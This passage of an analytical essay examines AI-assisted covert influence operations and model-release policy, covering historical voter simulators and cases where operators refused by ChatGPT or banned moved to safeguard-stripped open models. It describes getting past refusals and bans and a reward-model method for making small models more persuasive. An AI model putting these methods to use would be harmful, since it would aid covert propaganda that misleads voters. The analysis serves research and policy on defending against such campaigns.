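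Some of the missing evidence may still exist. Platforms that kept the posts of covert accounts they removed in 2019 and 2020 could run them through current detectors, after checking that the detectors recognise GPT-2's writing. Many matches would show that OpenAI's monitoring had missed misuse. Finding none would be less informative, since many of the posts would be too short to classify and the platforms may never have caught the most careful operators.

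## Earlier models of voters and populations

OpenAI had spent only nine months monitoring GPT-2, a content generator, for misuse when it published the full model. Audience simulators have a longer record, going back to 1959. Over that period, a company kept its model of American voters private, an army planned a model of revolution but had to abandon it, and a university team published a method of profiling people and warned about its misuse.

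### The People Machine

Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive who wanted to help the Democrats win back the White House, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in New York in 1959. Its main product, nicknamed the People Machine, was essentially a very large table. As *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) describes, the company divided the electorate into 480 voter types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". For each type, the table recorded 52 political characteristics, including past votes, intention to vote and opinions on issues.

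The figures came from old opinion polls covering 100,000 to 130,000 interviews, depending on the account. That averages more than 200 people per type, far more than a single poll could provide. But pollsters had not asked everyone every question, and the method relied on political attitudes being stable enough for an answer given in 1954 to be useful in 1960.

To predict votes from a table of past opinions, the staff had to decide which issues would matter in the election and write equations for how each type of voter would react. In 1960 they concentrated on religion because John F. Kennedy was a Catholic. Party loyalty drew a Protestant Democrat towards him, for instance, while religion might push the same voter away.

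An invented example with three voter types shows how such a prediction works. Suppose 80 per cent of Protestant Democrats usually vote Democratic, but a fifth of those voters would refuse to vote for a Catholic, so Kennedy's share falls to 64 per cent. Catholic independents usually split evenly, but an open argument about religion raises his share among them to 80 per cent. His share among Protestant Republicans stays at 10 per cent. The predicted result in each state depends on its mix of types.

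| | Rural state | Urban state |
|---|---|---|
| Protestant Democrats | 60% of voters | 30% of voters |
| Catholic independents | 10% of voters | 40% of voters |
| Protestant Republicans | 30% of voters | 30% of voters |
| Usual Democratic vote | 56% | 47% |
| Kennedy's vote if religion becomes the issue | 49.4% | 54.2% |

Kennedy loses the rural state and gains the urban one. Simulmatics's actual forecast was similar, according to the blog post *Summer Rerun* (2018). The company predicted that if Kennedy addressed the religious issue directly, he would lose eleven states with 122 electoral votes but win six with 132. It also thought most of the Protestants he would lose over religion had already left him. "The net worst has been done," it told the campaign, in a report quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018). It advised him to confront the prejudice openly.

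Less than three weeks after Robert Kennedy received this advice, his brother spoke about his faith to ministers in Houston. The timing doesn't show that the simulation led to the speech. GPB's *If Then*, a review of the historian Jill Lepore's 2020 book about Simulmatics, notes that the company wrote three reports for the campaign and that their effect is unclear. Lepore found that much of the advice was already "fairly commonplace political wisdom" among Kennedy's advisers. The simulation may therefore have added almost nothing to what they knew, even if its forecast was right.

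Kennedy also gave the speech in his own name, so it was not an influence operation, even though the campaign hid its research.

### How accurate the simulation was

For 1960, the simulation ranked the states outside the South by Kennedy's expected vote, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual results. For 1964, the researchers used equations based on civil rights, nuclear responsibility and social welfare to estimate Lyndon Johnson's percentage in each state, and the correlation rose to 0.90.

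These results are good but easy to misread. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) reports "82% accuracy" for the simulation, which appears to be the correlation misread as a percentage of correct predictions. A correlation measures how closely the forecasts rise and fall with the results. A model that put Kennedy ten points too high in every state would have a perfect correlation of 1 but predict the wrong winner in many states. The figures also don't show whether the simulation did better than a simpler method, such as assuming that states would keep their order from the previous election.

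Outsiders could examine the method because the researchers eventually published it. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the firm, described the project in a 1961 journal article with Robert Abelson. The book *Candidates, issues, and strategies* (Pool, 1964) presented the 1960 simulation, and a revised edition (Pool, Popkin and Abelson, 1965) added the 1964 election.

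Publication exposed at least one questionable choice. The reviewer in *Election Simulation* (1965) pointed out that the equation for Protestant Republicans started from their votes in 1956, the year of Dwight Eisenhower's landslide, which tilted the group's simulated vote towards Richard Nixon. Pool told the reviewer in correspondence that giving more weight to states with more electoral votes made little difference to the accuracy figures. Supporters of openness hope for this kind of checking, but it came about five years after the campaign received its forecasts.

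### How publicity helped the company

In 1959, before Simulmatics had a working product, Greenfield sent his proposal to Newton Minow, an adviser to the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson. According to GPB, Minow wrote to a colleague that the scheme was immoral, would not work and "should be declared illegal". He objected only in private, and the company still sold its work to the Democrats.

The public learned of the project after the election. *Before Google and Facebook* (Mnookin, 2020) recounts that in late December 1960, Harper's Magazine attributed Kennedy's narrow victory to a top-secret computer. Harold Lasswell, a political scientist at Yale, called the machine the "A-bomb of the social sciences". Kennedy's press secretary flatly denied that the campaign had used it, while Greenfield and his colleagues claimed credit for the victory, and both sides had an obvious interest in their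 own version.

Thomas Morgan, who wrote the Harper's article, was a friend of Greenfield's and had edited some of the company's reports. Another review of Lepore's book, the New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, reports that there was a brief outcry, but within a few months Simulmatics had new corporate clients and had hired Morgan to run its public relations. The company also sold shares to the public in 1961.

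This episode shows a problem with the policy of publishing with a warning. An article claiming that a machine can swing an election alarms most readers, but it also advertises the machine to a few potential buyers, and exaggerating the machine's power makes the advertisement more effective. Simulmatics seems to have understood this. Hoping for more publicity, it gave the novelist Eugene Burdick access to confidential files for *The 480*, a thriller about a very similar firm, but the novel damaged the company's reputation when it appeared in 1964.

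### Why Simulmatics failed

Jill Lepore's *IF THEN* lists The New York Times, the advertising agency Young & Rubicam and the Department of Defense among Simulmatics' clients. The range of work made the company's claims hard to check. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating people with language models, argues that Simulmatics promised so much that its predictions "could rarely be grounded or tested", and that recent simulators overreach in the same way.

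In Rochester, New York, for example, Simulmatics predicted without qualification that violence would break out at about 11 p.m. on Sunday 23 July. It is unclear whether a riot took place, but the company insisted that one had and that the police had defused it. If a quiet night can count as a successful prediction, almost no outcome could prove the model wrong.

Simulmatics' largest contract was in Vietnam, where the Pentagon paid it to assess the campaign to win over the population. None of the American staff in Saigon seemed able or willing to learn Vietnamese, and they told their interpreters little about the purpose of the interviews. The Department of Defense ended the work in 1967 after allegations of negligence and fraud, and the company went bankrupt in 1970. Lepore attributes its failure to scarce data, weak models and slow computers.

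The company failed because its products did not work well enough, not because of a law or public campaign. A later firm with more data and faster computers would not face the same limits. According to The New Republic, Lepore considers the People Machine no different, "at an elementary level", from what Cambridge Analytica later sold. But the resemblance doesn't show that Cambridge Analytica learned anything from Pool's book, and half a century of market research and political polling separates the two.

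### Project Camelot

Academic studies by Pool and a few other Simulmatics staff provided an early blueprint for Project Camelot, a US Army plan to model the causes of political unrest abroad. The Army gave the work to the Special Operations Research Office, a research centre it funded at American University in Washington. In December 1964 the centre wrote to scholars that it wanted a general model of societies that could be used to "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing countries. The organisers expected to spend several million dollars over three or four years.

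The project was not classified, but when Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist working in the United States, approached scholars in Santiago about it in the spring of 1965, he concealed the Army's role. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching there, had already declined an invitation that disclosed it, and he showed the letter to Chilean colleagues. Newspapers and members of the Chilean Senate denounced the project, and the American ambassador, who had not been told about it, complained to Washington. American troops had recently landed in the Dominican Republic, so Chileans had reason to be suspicious of a military study of revolutions. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, cancelled Camelot in July 1965, before the main research had begun.

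Exposure worked unusually well here because the project was easy to stop. It had a single funder, its researchers needed cooperation from scholars and governments in the countries they wanted to study, and there was no finished model to copy. By contrast, exposing an influence campaign does not take away a language model that its operators have already downloaded.

Demand for such research continued after the exposure. President Johnson had the State Department review government-funded social research abroad, which limited diplomatic embarrassment but did not prohibit the work. The research centre continued under a new name, and Simulmatics won its Vietnam contract the year after the cancellation. *The People Machine* (Spicer, 2020) describes projects in which the company searched foreign media for keywords that might signal a coming revolution, and says that the company often served to hide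 academics' part in military research. The scandal may not have driven the research out of sight, since the Pentagon might have hired private firms anyway. But outsiders would have had a harder time finding this work than a project whose organisers sent descriptions of it to foreign scholars.

### Predicting traits from Facebook likes

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel openly published a way to infer people's private traits from their Facebook likes. They used records from about 58,000 American volunteers, many of whom had also taken personality tests through an app Stillwell had built.

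The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, and entered a 1 wherever a person had liked a page. They then used a standard technique to compress the tens of thousands of columns into 100, so that pages with similar followers counted together. Finally, they used regression to find which combinations of these 100 numbers predicted each trait. The fitted model could score people who had never taken a test.

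The researchers reported that, given one randomly chosen Democrat and one randomly chosen Republican, the model would correctly identify which was which 85 per cent of the time. Classifying people one at a time is harder. The model's predictions of openness to experience, a trait in a common personality framework, were nearly as informative as a standard questionnaire. Other personality traits were harder to predict.

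"Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior" warned clearly that companies, governments or even a person's Facebook friends could use such software to infer intelligence, sexual orientation or political views without consent. It added that a prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life even if it was wrong. The paper treated this mainly as a danger to privacy. It listed advertising adapted to the reader's personality, a technique that could also be used to target voters, among the method's possible benefits, with insurance as the example.

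### From the study to Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, financed by the American billionaire Robert Mercer, was an offshoot of SCL, a British company that ran influence campaigns for governments and politicians. Cambridge Analytica's staff knew of the work on Facebook likes and wanted something similar for American voters. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, where Kosinski and Stillwell had done their research, discussed a collaboration between them and the company, but it never happened. Accounts differ on whether this was because the researchers objected to the company's political aims or because the parties disagreed about money.

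Kogan then built a substitute by having his own company pay people to take a personality quiz and give an app access to their Facebook accounts. About 270,000 did so. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect information about their friends, which brought the total to as many as 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz answers and Facebook likes to estimate personality scores for millions of Americans, and passed the results to SCL.

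The company did not get the original team's data, but it copied the published approach. The refusal delayed it by some months and meant it had to pay to collect its own records. The 2013 paper's contribution is less certain. Another group had published predictions of personality from Facebook profiles in 2011, and the statistical techniques were in ordinary textbooks. A competent analyst with the same data could probably have managed without the paper, although its striking results made the idea easier to sell.

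The data were harder to get, and Facebook controlled them. In 2014 it announced that apps would lose access to most information about users' friends, and existing apps lost it the following year. This stopped others from repeating Kogan's collection but did not affect the data he had already taken. When The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted and accepted assurances that they had been. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, gave his account to newspapers in Britain and the United States. The company lost clients and closed that May, a year and a half after the presidential election it was accused of influencing.

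### What investigators found

The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, seized the company's equipment and reported her final conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. She found that its methods were mostly well-known techniques run on widely available software, much of it free. The company's claim to hold thousands of pieces of information on every American adult appeared to be exaggerated. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, a common fault in models fitted too closely to their sample. Internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the company's claims.

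These findings weaken LeRon Shults's inference from Cambridge Analytica that others would build models like his anyway. The company is good evidence that political consultants will use whatever prediction tools they can get, but little evidence that they had anything as elaborate as his simulated societies.

Nobody has shown that the targeting changed an election result. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Ted Cruz's campaign, an early client, had tested the company's predictions in Oklahoma and found that more than half of the predicted Cruz supporters preferred another candidate. In the same report, company executives conceded that they had not used psychological profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. If that is true, the technique at the centre of the scandal played no part in his victory, although the company did other data work for him.

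In 2017 Kosinski, Stillwell and two colleagues published experiments in which adverts matched to people's personalities led to up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched ones. The products included cosmetics, which people may buy on a whim. Critics noted that Facebook's software had partly determined who saw which advert, so the groups may have differed in other ways. More recent experiments have tested political messages written by language models.

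The harm investigators could establish was to privacy, and it did not depend on whether the models were accurate. Millions of people had their information collected because a friend took a quiz, and they had no chance to refuse.

### How the three cases compare

| | Who held the model | What was public | Documented harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulmatics | A private company | Nothing during the 1960 campaign; a journal article in 1961 and a book in 1964 | No proven effect on the election; a failed programme in Vietnam | Poor results and bankruptcy |
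| Project Camelot | Nobody, since the Army never completed it | The plan, with the Army's role hidden from some Chilean scholars | A diplomatic dispute and distrust of foreign researchers | Exposure, then cancellation |
| Facebook likes and Cambridge Analytica | A university team, then a company that built its own version | The method and a warning, but not the company's work | Data taken from millions without their consent; no proven effect on votes | Facebook restricted the data; the company closed after exposure |

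Simulmatics kept its model secret and sold the forecasts to a political client, so secrecy did not prevent use. Kosinski and his colleagues included a warning when they published their work, and a company copied their approach within about a year. There is no comparable case in which the same team published without a warning, so nobody can tell whether the warning deterred other imitators. Exposure ended Project Camelot but brought Simulmatics new business. It also led to Cambridge Analytica's closure, but only after the elections that people were worried about.

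The three cases also differ too much to show which release policy does least harm. Polls, field research and Facebook records were scarce inputs that someone could withhold, but a general language model can produce a rough forecast from only a description of its audience. Historians can study these projects only because someone exposed them or preserved their records, so the table would omit any voter model that a government or company built and used in secret.

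## Whether operators who are shut out switch to open models

A developer that hosts a language model can refuse a covert campaign's requests and ban its accounts, but the people behind the campaign can then download a different model. The more often this displacement happens, the less harm a developer prevents by restricting access. The available evidence is a handful of cases from 2024 to 2026, most of which came to light because somebody was careless. Ideally, researchers would follow a large number of operators after a refusal and record how many gave up, how many found another model and how well their campaigns did afterwards, but nobody has published such records.

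### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI describes a six-part plan that included hostile comments about her and complaints about immigration and the cost of living. The model refused to help, and the user stopped sending requests.

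At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead with most of the original plan, so the refusal had delayed it by two weeks at most. OpenAI then searched for the campaign online and found a hashtag from the report on several platforms, along with matching cartoons. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

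The campaign reached almost nobody. Its most popular YouTube video had four views, its most popular picture on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108, and its posts on X typically drew no response. The refusal probably doesn't explain this, because the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, and campaigns that did use ChatGPT have often done no better.

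It is also unclear what the operators used instead. The user's reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", which relied on open-weight models running on its own machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was about the wider programme, not the campaign against Takaichi. One account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so somebody probably used an image generator. But people could have written the plan and the comments themselves, since another report mentioned 300 operators in that province alone.

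ChatGPT's refusal clearly did not stop a well-staffed state organisation. It is less certain that the refusal pushed the organisation towards open models, because its teams may already have been using them. The user also kept returning to ChatGPT for editing, so an operator can switch to other models for some tasks and keep using ChatGPT for others.

### CopyCop's own servers

A Russian network called CopyCop provides better evidence of a lasting change. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, counted at least 300 websites that the network set up that year. Most posed as local news outlets, and others as political parties or fact-checkers. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow research centre and the GRU, Russia's military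 intelligence agency.

The network had used commercial models, but by 2025 it was very likely running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. The evidence is circumstantial. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train Western models on, and he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. In an interview with French television, he showed a script for running models locally. One of the network's articles contained leftover model output with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of the Llama model that Recorded Future suspects the network used. The Washington Post and the US Treasury reported that the GRU paid for the servers.

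Recorded Future does not link the change to a particular ban or refusal. Dougan complained that there were "no very good models" for spreading Russian news, because the available ones had a Western bias. He may therefore have left hosted models because he disliked their output, rather than because a company shut him out.

The change seems to have lowered the quality of the network's articles. Some ended with the model's remarks about its rewriting, and others contained a request for more context or an apology that it could not visit websites. Recorded Future thinks the altered models probably caused these errors, since removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions.

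This explanation is plausible, but there are others. The suspected models have only 8 billion parameters, and models that small make mistakes even when unaltered. Networks that use ChatGPT have published similar leftovers, which suggests that careless automation is part of the problem. Researchers would need error rates for the same network before and after the change to separate these causes, and Recorded Future doesn't provide them.

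The errors may not have mattered much to CopyCop. It uses the models mainly to rewrite real news, which fills its sites with ordinary articles and makes them look genuine. In April 2025 Recorded Future identified 35 new sites aimed at Americans. Six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or appeared on social media, and the other 29 only republished rewritten news. The stories that spread widely were typically faked videos and staged interviews that sympathetic influencers helped promote. Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks. Worse rewrites would do little to reduce that impact. The models also let the network publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time.

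### An American network that changed models

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts that used language models to reply to real people's posts. The accounts posed as conservatives and targeted American federal elections. According to RSN's copy of the NBC News story *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, they had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024. They supported Donald Trump and took sides in four Senate races. The two Clemson University researchers did not know who ran the network but thought it was probably American, because it focused on local causes with no obvious connection to a foreign government.

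The network started with ChatGPT and switched in June 2024 to an open model with fewer restrictions on content, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). Broken posts revealed both models. The campaign was still running when the study appeared at the end of September. Engagement was fairly low, and Linvill told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year.

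The operators of this network probably had far fewer resources than the GRU. Their 686 accounts published 130,000 posts in about eight months, an average of less than one per account per day, and a single computer could easily have produced them all. The case for restricting access depends heavily on small operators being unable to find a substitute, and this network found one within months of starting.

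The operators didn't need to remove any safeguards, because someone else had already altered the model and published it. One of the two models that Recorded Future suspects CopyCop of using appears to come from the same family. If so, a Russian network with military funding and an apparently unrelated American network both used models from the same altered family.

It is not known whether OpenAI had banned or refused the American operators before they switched. They may have moved because the open model was cheaper or produced more aggressive text. Because the network did the same job with both models, researchers could still compare the models' quality by measuring how often people answered its replies before and after June, allowing for the growing interest in the election.

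### Operators who stayed with ChatGPT

Many operators still use restricted models. In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China. One ran the campaign about data centres and electricity prices. The other asked for large batches of short comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy, in languages that included Italian and Japanese. OpenAI could not say why the operators had chosen an American model when capable Chinese ones were free to download.

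The group that wrote about tariffs may have used more than one source of text. Its accounts on X repeatedly interacted with accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data, and OpenAI thought they all probably belonged to the same network. But none of the false claims seemed to have been written with OpenAI's models. People may have written them, or the operators may have used another model.

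In August OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a fake research body called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's website, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The website itself did not depend on ChatGPT, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work.

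The bans did not close the institute. Its website was still publishing nine days after OpenAI exposed it, according to Jessica Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. But Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Brandt argues that AI companies can see important activity that platforms and governments may miss. Investigators lose this source of information when operators move to a private model.

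The two cases from October 2026 were more serious. OpenAI rates operations on a six-level scale, where 1 means a campaign stayed on one platform and reached nobody beyond it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that most operations score 1 or 2. The campaign about data centres scored 1 and the fake institute scored 3. In October OpenAI gave a 5 to a Russian operation in Latin America and a 4 to an Iranian operation.

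The Russian operation controlled a supposed research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Its operators also spread fake recordings. In one, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to warn that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for recordings. But they used it mostly for reports to a superior. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign content with its models.

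The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare pitches to editors. The earliest article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT throughout, OpenAI took more than a year to stop them.

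OpenAI has given its two highest scores to operators who stayed with a hosted model. ChatGPT may have contributed little to their success, which owed much to the unwitting researchers and to the editors who accepted the articles. Still, the operators evidently thought using it was worth the risk of exposure. A hosted model is convenient, and it is unlikely to refuse to write a polite email to an editor or a monthly staff report.

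### The operators nobody sees

OpenAI's reports cover only OpenAI's users, so they can't show whether most operators use ChatGPT. In a hypothetical example, 40 operators use a hosted model and 60 run open models on their own machines. The host catches 20 of its 40, but outside investigators catch only three of the other 60 because they have no logs. Hosted models then account for 87 per cent of publicly known cases but only 40 per cent of all cases.

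The known local cases are also unusual. Investigators identified the American network's models from broken posts, and CopyCop's partly from leftover text and partly from what Dougan himself said. OpenAI learned of the Chinese programme because a user asked ChatGPT to edit the programme's reports. A careful operator who ran a good open model, checked the output and never mentioned it would not have been found in any of these ways. The known cases therefore probably make local models look clumsier than they are when skilled operators use them.

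The same problem affects the host's own records. After the refusal in October 2025, the user who had asked OpenAI for help with a campaign went quiet, then returned two weeks later. If the user had not returned, the refusal would have looked like a success. When an account goes quiet, the host can't tell whether the operator has given up, downloaded another model or opened a new account under a different name.

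OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, so the cases in its reports aren't a random sample, even of the operations it has caught. It competes with the Chinese developers whose open models appear in its February report, and it has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. These aren't reasons to dismiss its findings, some of which outsiders can check against public posts.

### Whether a small open model is good enough

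How much operators lose by switching depends on how good the alternative is. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested four models small enough to run on ordinary high-end computers. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was the model built into Google's Chrome browser.

Olejnik wrote eight political personas, ranging from far left to far right, each with its own style and tone. Four models answered 180 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In one version of the task a model replied to the original post, and in the other it argued against the comment that had won the discussion. Each model wrote one reply for every combination of persona, post and version, for a total of 11,520 replies.

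None of the replies was a refusal, and the models were standard versions, not ones altered to remove safeguards. A second round of automatic marking scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the persona's style, tone and politics, and the models' typical scores were a little above 4. The choice of model explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation in these scores, while the choice of persona mattered much more. The far-left and far-right personas also became more extreme when they had someone to argue with. Depending on the model, between 42 and 64 per cent of their replies counted as extreme in the first version of the task, and between 69 and 85 per cent in the second, where they had an opponent.

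The models held a political line well but were worse at keeping to length. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, and in the first version no model came within 20% of that target more than a quarter of the time. An operator could correct this with simple software.

One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, scored all the replies, including its own. It gave its own the lowest average score for matching the persona, so there is no sign of bias in its own favour, but no human checked the scores. Olejnik tested only English and did not measure persuasion, so a reply that scored 5 might not persuade anyone. The experiment shows that small models differ little from one another at this task, but it included no large hosted model, so it does not show how far they fall short of the model an operator might have to give up.

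Olejnik concludes that governments should put less effort into restricting models and more into detecting campaigns, perhaps by looking for accounts whose views and manner are unnaturally consistent. The models refused none of the requests, which supports part of this conclusion because it shows that the safeguards in ordinary small models offer little protection against this kind of request. Olejnik also argued that covert operators could not safely rely on another company's servers, and wrote in 2025 that no confirmed state actor had run a significant operation that way. The 2026 cases weaken this argument. OpenAI did not attribute the October operations to a particular government agency, but their operators relied on ChatGPT for months of sensitive paperwork.

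### Estimating what refusals and bans achieve

An invented example shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose 100 operators have campaigns of equal effect, and a hosted model starts refusing their requests and banning their accounts. Twenty of them stop. Fifty switch to an open model that makes them 80 per cent as effective as before. Thirty stay, evade some of the controls and lose half their effect to bans. The share of the original effect that remains is

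E = s × q + h × (1 − b)

where s is the share of operators who switch, q is how effective the open model makes them, h is the share who stay, and b is the share of their effect that bans remove. Here

E = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

so 55 per cent of the effect survives and the controls have removed 45 per cent. If the open model is just as good as the hosted one, q rises to 1 and 65 per cent survives.

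That second figure assumes that the operators who stayed have no reason to move, which seems unlikely. If they can avoid all bans by downloading an equally good model, many will. If all 30 switch, 80 per cent of the effect remains, and the only benefit left comes from the 20 who stopped. The table compares these three cases with two others, all using invented numbers.

| Assumption | From those who switch | From those who stay | Effect that survives |
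|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 15 | 55% |
| Open model equally good, same choices | 50 | 15 | 65% |
| Open model equally good, nobody stays | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Bans come late and remove only a fifth of the effect | 40 | 24 | 64% |
| Only ten operators stop, and 60 switch | 48 | 15 | 63% |

The late bans in the table are realistic. The Bolivian government had to deny the story about the water supply in May 2026, and OpenAI didn't announce its bans until October. A ban that late can't undo the damage, though it may still prevent another campaign.

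The example also treats all operators as equal, although those most able to switch may do the most harm. If each of the 50 who switch originally had twice the effect of any other operator, the total at the start would be 150 units. The switchers would keep 80 and the others 15, so 63 per cent of the total effect would remain instead of 55. CopyCop, with its hundreds of sites and reported military funding, is the sort of operator that would raise the figure.

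These percentages measure the effect of refusals and bans on a hosted model. They don't directly measure what would happen if its developer published the weights. If the hosted model is clearly better than any open one, publishing it would give all 100 operators a better tool that nobody could take away, and most of the 45 per cent reduction would disappear. If an equally good open model already exists, operators who wanted to escape the controls could already have switched to it. The 20 who stopped did so even though they could have downloaded that model, so releasing another might not bring them back. Publishing the weights would then do little extra harm, provided the developer has judged the existing models correctly, but it could not recall its own model if it turned out to be wrong.

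Existing open models are probably good enough for a campaign that needs short comments in a common language. The American network managed with one in 2024, and Olejnik's small models held their personas well a year later. The gap between open and hosted models may be wider for harder work, such as writing long articles that editors will accept or imitating an official document in a less common language. Two of the operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 used ChatGPT for this kind of work, which may mean that the hosted model still has an advantage, though the operators may just have found it convenient.

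Better estimates of s, q, h and b would require hosts and social media platforms to combine their records. A host knows when it banned an operator, and a platform can see whether the operator's accounts kept posting, how much they posted and whether their writing changed. At present the two mostly cooperate to remove the accounts, as Meta did in August, which ends the observation just as it would become informative. A platform could learn more by watching a few low-impact networks for some weeks after a ban before removing them, but some users would see covert propaganda in the meantime.

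## How much a model adds to a campaign's effect

Losing access to a hosted model matters to an operator only if the model was making the campaign more effective. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of an open release, designed for any kind of misuse. The right-hand column applies it to influence operations.

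| Step | What the assessor asks | For influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | A small firm that needs comments, or a state agency that needs fake journalists |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open models? | Human writers have run large campaigns for years |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits that harm? | Platforms remove accounts, and reporters expose networks |
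| 4. Marginal risk | What does the release add, given steps 2 and 3? | Cheaper, more plentiful or more persuasive messages |
| 5. New defences | How easily could people respond? | Platforms can adapt fairly quickly, readers' habits only slowly |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could turn out wrong? | How good models become, and how many people see the messages |

The answer at step 4 depends on the baseline. Suppose a campaign changes 100 votes with human writers, 140 with the best open model already available and 145 with a new model. The new model adds 45 votes compared with human writers, but publishing it adds only five, because the campaign could already use the existing open model. An assessor can also compare open release with hosted access to the same model, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that the assessor must then check how well the host's safeguards work in practice.

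They worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find software flaws, partly because attackers and defenders had long had similar tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people with no editing skill make them and good defences seemed hard to find. They did not work through influence operations, but they graded an earlier analysis of disinformation, which omitted existing defences and gave no evidence of marginal risk. Six of the seven misuse studies they graded were incomplete. The conclusions of those studies may still be right, but the studies alone don't establish them. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such baselines.

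Even a complete assessment would not settle whether to publish, because the method doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of openness and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

Campaigns can produce a lot of material without a model. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of their campaign around the 2016 American election. One person with a language model could now generate that many in an afternoon. But a model doesn't supply the 470 pages, accounts and groups through which the agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. Researchers still disagree about the campaign's effect.

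### Model size and extra training

A better model might add to a campaign's effect by making its messages more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

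Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the scale of training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because the company trained them differently after the main training run. That difference is larger than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in scale.

The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. Further training on about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. They also tried using a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6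 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study estimated that gaining those three points from scale alone would have taken nearly 80 times as much training computation.

The Llama result matters for release decisions because models of that size can run on a laptop. If an operator can train one to the level of a leading hosted model, restricting access to the hosted model achieves less. A developer who tests a small model only as published will also underestimate what it can do after further training, in this case by a third. But publishing another small model adds less risk, because people already have copies of Llama that they can train in the same way.

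However, the small open model caught up with help from a hosted one. Its reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI could refuse a propagandist this service, at least if it recognised the purpose. An open model might serve as the reward model instead, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try this. The propagandist would also need tens of thousands of conversations in which people reported their opinions. The trained Llama matched only the older GPT-4o, and the version from March 2025 scored higher, at 11.8 points.

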